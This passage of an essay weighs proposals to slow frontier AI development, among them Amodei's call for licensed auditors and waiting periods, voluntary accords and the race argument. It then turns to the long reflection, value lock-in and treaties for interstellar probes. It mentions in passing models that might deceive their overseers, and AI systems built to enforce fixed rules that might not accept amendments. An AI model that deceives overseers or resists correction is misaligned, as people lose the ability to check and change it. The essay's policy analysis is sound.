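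OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with a lower number meaning better prediction. If a model gives the correct next pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the model's perplexity is the inverse, 4.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that developers can calculate early in training. But developers divide text into pieces differently, which changes the score. If one model has a perplexity of 16 on a page, and a second assigns the same probability to the whole page but divides it into twice as many pieces, the second scores 4. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate the figure differently. An outside body could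 set a standard text and method, but good prediction would still be only indirect evidence of whether a model can deceive its overseers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts more emphasis on the law. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out what he wants from legislation for the leading developers:

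- They would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every company with roughly an employee's access.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work.
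- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. If the first generation took 120 days and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten generations would take about 240 days. A fixed 90-day wait between generations would stretch that to about 1,050 days. The real effect would be smaller, since the company's staff and older models could keep working during the waits.

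Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would give about 366 days in the same example. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

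Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The complaint is fair, though the post also mentions that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is also not a complete halt, since smaller internal research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

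Amodei's plan is a stronger procedure than Altman and Brockman's because it gives somebody else the power to refuse. UA.News points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But Amodei hasn't given values for his thresholds, so nobody can yet tell which models they would stop.

### Outside checks so far

Pressure for outside control has come partly from AI companies' own staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories want the means to slow down when necessary, but do not say when that would be.

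Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to banking supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. But banking supervisors can also give orders. Evaluators who can only report what they find, as METR and Redwood did, make it harder for a company to hide a problem but can't make the company wait.

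In late September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable they agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. Auditors hired by the company are better than none, but a bad report would not oblige the company to stop anything. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a June executive order under which developers can share models with the government before release is also voluntary.

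President Trump has so far opposed anything stricter. In September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have used the word for AI in general because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The companies may also be unable to slow down together without him. UA.News notes that an agreement among competitors to do so could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

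### The race argument

A common objection to preconditions for building superintelligence is that only careful developers will obey them, so careless ones will succeed first. Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its promise to pause, and governments make it about each other. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, accept part of it, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

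The argument is sound only under some conditions. Suppose a careful developer could build superintelligence now with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or after a pause with a 2 per cent risk. A careless rival would run a 20 per cent risk.

| Situation | Total risk if the careful developer goes ahead | Total risk if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The rival would overtake during the pause, and whoever succeeds first can safely stop the other | 10% | 20% |
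| The rival is too far behind to overtake, and whoever succeeds first can safely stop the other | 10% | 2% |
| Both will build it whatever happens, and neither can stop the other | 28% | about 22% |

The race argument works only in the first row. Going ahead is better when the rival's chance of overtaking exceeds 44 per cent. If the rival's risk were 12 per cent instead of 20, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent, so a developer has to be much more careful than its rival to justify hurrying.

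That chance depends mainly on how long the pause is compared with the lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had given up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. A company with a lead of that size can delay for six weeks and stay ahead. Despite its own delay, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A ten-year pause by one company or one country would almost certainly let somebody else overtake it.

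In the third row, going first doesn't help, because the careless rival's system arrives anyway and adds its risk to the first developer's. People who make the race argument therefore have to explain how the winner would stop everyone else. The winner could perhaps persuade them, defend against their systems, or shut them down by force, but using force would give one company or government the kind of power that Ball fears from a global regulator.

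Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his participation by saying that superintelligence would happen even without him. If all the leading companies reason like this, each speeds up because of the others, even those that would rather stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that although Anthropic hopes competition will spread good safety practices, by competing it also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

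None of this counts against a rule that binds every serious competitor. If both developers in the example had to wait until the risk was 2 per cent, neither could gain by hurrying. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from the White House as the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A federal law could address competition within the United States, but not competition from China.

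In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he thinks Amodei relies too much on what America can do alone. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not win the race, though he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

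Their disagreement comes down to how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If a year or two is enough, a domestic slowdown might fit within the American lead. If it takes ten years, only an agreement with China could provide the time. Lifland's plan has the advantage of setting a default in case the talks fail. But a pause that both sides know to be temporary also gives China a reason to stall while it catches up, so he would have to set a deadline for the talks.

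Chinese and American leaders have taken only a small step so far. After their meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

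## Postponing humanity's largest choices

If people learned to build superintelligence safely, they would still have to decide what to use it for. They could send ships to settle other stars, or set machines to enforce one constitution forever, and later generations might be unable to undo either choice. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity first hold a "long reflection", in which it would work out what is of value after making its own extinction very unlikely and before taking steps like these.

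Suggested lengths for the long reflection run from a few centuries to a million years (EA Forum, *Long reflection*). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described a very demanding version. Perhaps ten billion people, far more intelligent and knowledgeable than people today, would spend 10,000 years debating what matters. Meanwhile, they would not move to the stars or commit civilisation to any one plan.

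### What Ord's precondition asks

Ord asks for much less in *The Precipice* (2020). In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord says people need to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, but they can move forward before they have finished working out which future is best. He compares this period of reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries while ordinary life and progress continued.

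Ord's precondition would allow new medicines, new taxes and a Moon base that its crew could abandon. It would also allow a new railway, whereas a halt to all lasting change would not, because towns grow up around the stations and are expensive to move. It would hold back a fleet of self-copying probes or a constitution that nobody could ever amend. Because the precondition applies to each step separately, people could approve a scientific probe to another star while still debating whether to settle the galaxy.

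Ord also suggests keeping as many options open as possible. This can mean ruling out a few, such as deliberate extinction, because choosing it would eliminate all the others. Even for extinction, he would rather require a large supermajority than forbid the choice. But he doesn't say who would judge whether people were confident enough, so his precondition, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, has no designated body to decide whether it has been met.

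### The argument from moral uncertainty

MacAskill starts from past moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery. People today are probably making equally bad errors, and if they settle the galaxy before noticing, those errors may spread too far to correct. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post by one of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, gives factory farming as an example.

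Moral theories that thoughtful people hold today can also have opposite implications. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while the critical-level view adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If the threshold is 10, a plan that would create a trillion people with a welfare of 5 each is worth plus 5 trillion under totalism and minus 5 trillion under the critical-level view.

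The case for waiting assumes that reflection improves judgement. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that anyone who doubts this should want people to reflect less than they do now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This use of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a fair reply to someone who rejects all further reflection, but it doesn't show that 10,000 years would be better than ten. The history of slavery is mixed evidence that reflection improves judgement, because abolition came through revolts and wars as well as argument. Ord himself thinks political debate today falls far short of the standard required, which is to reach conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that people first have to repair flaws in their own reasoning and may not succeed.

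The argument also assumes that people's views would converge or that people could compromise. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view if there is one. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts it, because more thinking will not produce one answer if good values can exclude each other. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he points out that Europeans have failed for two thousand years to reconcile classical ideals with Christian ones.

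MacAskill's fallback is to divide the universe. In 2018 he imagined about a thousand galaxies for each person alive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about ten billion, which leaves roughly one per person, with 100 billion stars each. This division would satisfy people who want different things for themselves, but not people who object to what others do in their own galaxies. Someone who holds the critical-level view, for example, would regard those trillion lives as a disaster wherever they were.

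Finally, little must be lost by waiting. Ten thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to seven hours in an 80-year life, and Bostrom's older argument about the far future supports waits of that kind. But people have to survive the wait. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent would require an annual risk of one in a million. Ord's estimate for this century, which Stocker quotes, is 1 in 6, or about 1 in 550 a year, so the annual risk would first have to fall by a factor of about 1,800.

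A shorter reflection could tolerate a much higher annual risk. If it lasted ten years, it could stay within the same 1 per cent limit at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that with help from AI, people might make more progress in a few years than they could make unaided in a thousand. Stocker thinks this is the best reply to his own doubts, but he notes that someone would have to build the AI first and could make irreversible mistakes on the way. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer the AI to supply arguments while people make the judgements.

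The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, warns against relying on wiser descendants to prevent terrible futures. If careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the danger will already have passed. The worst outcomes would probably come from events that slipped out of control before such people had any say, so a plan to reflect later is a poor reason to neglect those dangers now.

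### Hanson's objection and the risk of stagnation

The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change is too common to stop. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. Preventing this for centuries would require a true world government and far more coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson also argues that people would grow used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

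Most of these objections are to a halt to all lasting change, which Ord does not propose. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so his view is closer to Ord's than his title suggests. But his worry about how the pause would end also applies to a narrow ban. The smallpox stocks have survived since 2002 partly because destroying them depended on a consensus that was never reached. A ban on settling other stars could likewise persist long after most people wanted to lift it.

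A long pause might also make people worse at thinking. In war and trade, people suffer for misunderstanding the world, and engineers learn of their mistakes when their bridges fall down. Philosophers cut off from such tests for centuries might come to prefer pleasant or fashionable ideas. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argues that people should reflect while they expand, because each step in a long argument may be wrong and people have to check their conclusions by trying things.

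Ord can reply that engineers and traders would carry on as usual. How long they could do so depends on how fast the economy grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse say people use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that the Sun emits at least a billion times more energy than the Earth receives. Energy use could therefore grow about ten trillion times within the solar system. At 2 per cent a year, that would take 1,500 years, and a ban on leaving the solar system would hardly matter until near the end. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years, or even every few months, once robots build the factories. If it doubled every year, people would reach the limit in 43 years, and the pressure to lift the ban would come much sooner.

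### Securing the pause

Stocker sees no way to reach the long reflection without first making the decisions it is meant to postpone. To remove the danger of nuclear war, for example, people might have to create a world government or let one country monopolise the weapons, but whether to do either is one of the questions they were supposed to reflect on.

Ord acknowledges the tension and says people may have to fix a few constraints in place to avoid a worse kind of lock-in. He suggests making those constraints very hard, but not impossible, to overturn, as constitutions do. MichaelA adds that a world that had already made extinction very unlikely would probably have learned how to stop single parties from acting dangerously, since it could hardly have become safe otherwise. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that people would make the hardest political choice before the reflection,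 when they will have thought about it least.

Suppose a treaty with inspections would keep the risk of extinction at 1 in 2,000 a year. A world government would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, but would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, counted here as a loss equal to extinction. Over a century, the total risk is about 5 per cent with the treaty and 11 per cent with the world government. The world government is safer only if the period of reflection lasts more than about 260 years. Institutions that people can still undo can therefore be enough for a short reflection, while a very long one strengthens the case for institutions that they can't. This is a good reason to apply Ord's precondition to the safety measures too, instead of treating safety as a separate stage that comes first.

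Stocker also expects somebody to break the pause. If a group would gain more by being the first to explore the galaxy than by waiting, it has a selfish reason to go, and the more other groups expect someone to go, the less reason they have to wait. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop a group from breaking the pause.

A bargain made early enough might prevent it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a 20 per cent chance of ending up with everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, because the total would be so large that the first fifth is worth far more to it than the rest. Rivals can all gain from such a deal only while nobody knows who will win, because a clear winner has little reason to share. The deal still needs enforcement, but a country that expects a large share has less to gain by cheating.

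### Keeping values and institutions open to change

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use an AI to permanently enforce a constitution as its drafters intended. The power would give the AI control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. It would periodically run the original copy to check that later versions had kept the same goals. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such institutions could probably pursue fixed values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Rulers might also design digital citizens, or their own children, to agree with them.

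A precondition against permanently fixing one set of values could avoid the question of which values are right. For example, it could forbid giving an AI the power to enforce a law unless people kept a working procedure for amending that law. An inspector could easily check that the procedure existed on paper, but it would be much harder to check that the AI would obey an amendment it had not seen before.

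Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started negotiating permanent agreements after five years and brought them into force four years later.

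Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but its members could not use their satellites to stay in power, as rulers could use a loyal robot army. Forethought warns of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, then uses those 20 to become secure for another 40. Ten such terms would last 10,230 years. A government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. To be likely to last that long, it would have to become safer over time. An expiry date therefore needs somebody outside the government who can enforce it.

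Time limits also suit institutions better than they suit bans. Governments can write a new charter for a space agency if the old one lapses by mistake. But if a ban on interstellar ships lapses for a week, a ship might leave, and renewing the ban would not bring it back.

Dispersing power makes a takeover by one ruler less likely. Forethought suggests that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that American allies build on their strength in chipmaking. But dispersing power also worsens the unilateralist's curse, because more parties could launch a settlement ship on their own. Dispersed power works best with a few shared rules about acts that any one party could take alone.

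Space is a promising area for such rules because nobody has yet claimed much of it. Russia grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from the land. A country that seized most of the solar system's resources could gain a far larger advantage without fighting anyone. Forethought considers banning ownership of certain resources, requiring multilateral approval, and adopting rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. A government that doubts the space economy will ever grow that large gives up little by agreeing to rules with this threshold.

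The early wording of space treaties could matter for a long time, since the Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on space by about 2027. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention at the start of rapid AI progress, where countries that verifiably paused development could help draft treaties on matters including space resources. The United States, which has the most to gain from moving first, is currently very permissive about private companies extracting space resources.

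### The first ship to another star

The first settlers of another star system might be machines. In a scenario Forethought describes, a small probe carries an AI and tiny robots, which build an industrial base from local materials. Nobody can make such a probe today, though energy would not be the main obstacle. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in about five days, ignoring losses and the energy needed to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could launch ten billion such probes at 99 per cent of light speed.

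Forethought suggests a treaty clause that makes travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow only missions verified as scientific. A rule covering every departing object would catch harmless craft like the two Voyager probes, but an exemption for science would be easy to abuse, because robots that can build a telescope can probably build a factory. A safer rule would require review of any craft that could copy itself or start an industry, whatever its stated purpose. The review should begin when someone starts building the launcher, since a one-kilogram probe could leave days after it is finished.

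Under Ord's standard, the sponsor could try to show that this one settlement would leave the larger choices open, without having to show which moral theory is true. For instance, the probe might be able to settle only one star system and be unable to send out more probes. Reviewers with rival moral views could then each say whether they would regard that limited settlement as a disaster, which is a much easier question than what to do with the galaxy.

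MacAskill and Moorhouse want approval to require a high degree of international consensus but don't give a number. Requiring unanimity would let one country block settlement forever, as Hanson fears. One answer is a threshold that falls over time, say from three-quarters of countries in the first 50 years to two-thirds in the next 50 and a simple majority after that. The ship would not launch until the threshold was met. A minority could then delay the launch but not prevent it indefinitely, although a majority that expected to win eventually would have less reason to compromise. No existing body could hold a binding vote on this, so the countries able to launch would have to create one and accept its decision.

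An interstellar ship travelling close to the speed of light is almost impossible to recall. If it travels at 99 per cent of light speed and people order it back a year after launch, the order reaches it 100 years after launch, 99 light years away. The ship would reach any closer star before the order did. A ship at a tenth of light speed would get the same order about six weeks after people sent it, with more than 40 years of travel to the nearest star still ahead. A speed limit would therefore give people decades to change their minds, provided the ship obeyed.

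A better design would require permission to start instead of depending on a recall. The probe could arrive with its factories locked and build only a receiver until a coded permission came from home. Without the signal, it would build nothing else. A report and reply would take about eight and a half years from the nearest star and 200 years from a star 100 light years away. That wait is short compared with how long a settlement might last. But the lock would be only as reliable as the inspection before launch, because a sponsor could hide a second code. Whoever held the real code would also control the settlement.

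MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss AI systems that would verifiably enforce a treaty. One of these could travel with the ship and hold the settlers to their promises without help from Earth. But a machine built to enforce fixed rules for a very long time is the technology that makes permanent lock-in possible. To avoid lock-in, the system would have to accept amendments from Earth, and the settlers might reasonably ask why people light years away should keep governing them.

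If settlers broke the rules, people at home might be unable to do much about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, so the first arrivals could keep what they took. This is conjecture about warfare that nobody has seen, but it would be cautious to design a treaty as if it were true. Nearly all enforcement would then have to happen before departure, by controlling the launchers and inspecting what they carry.
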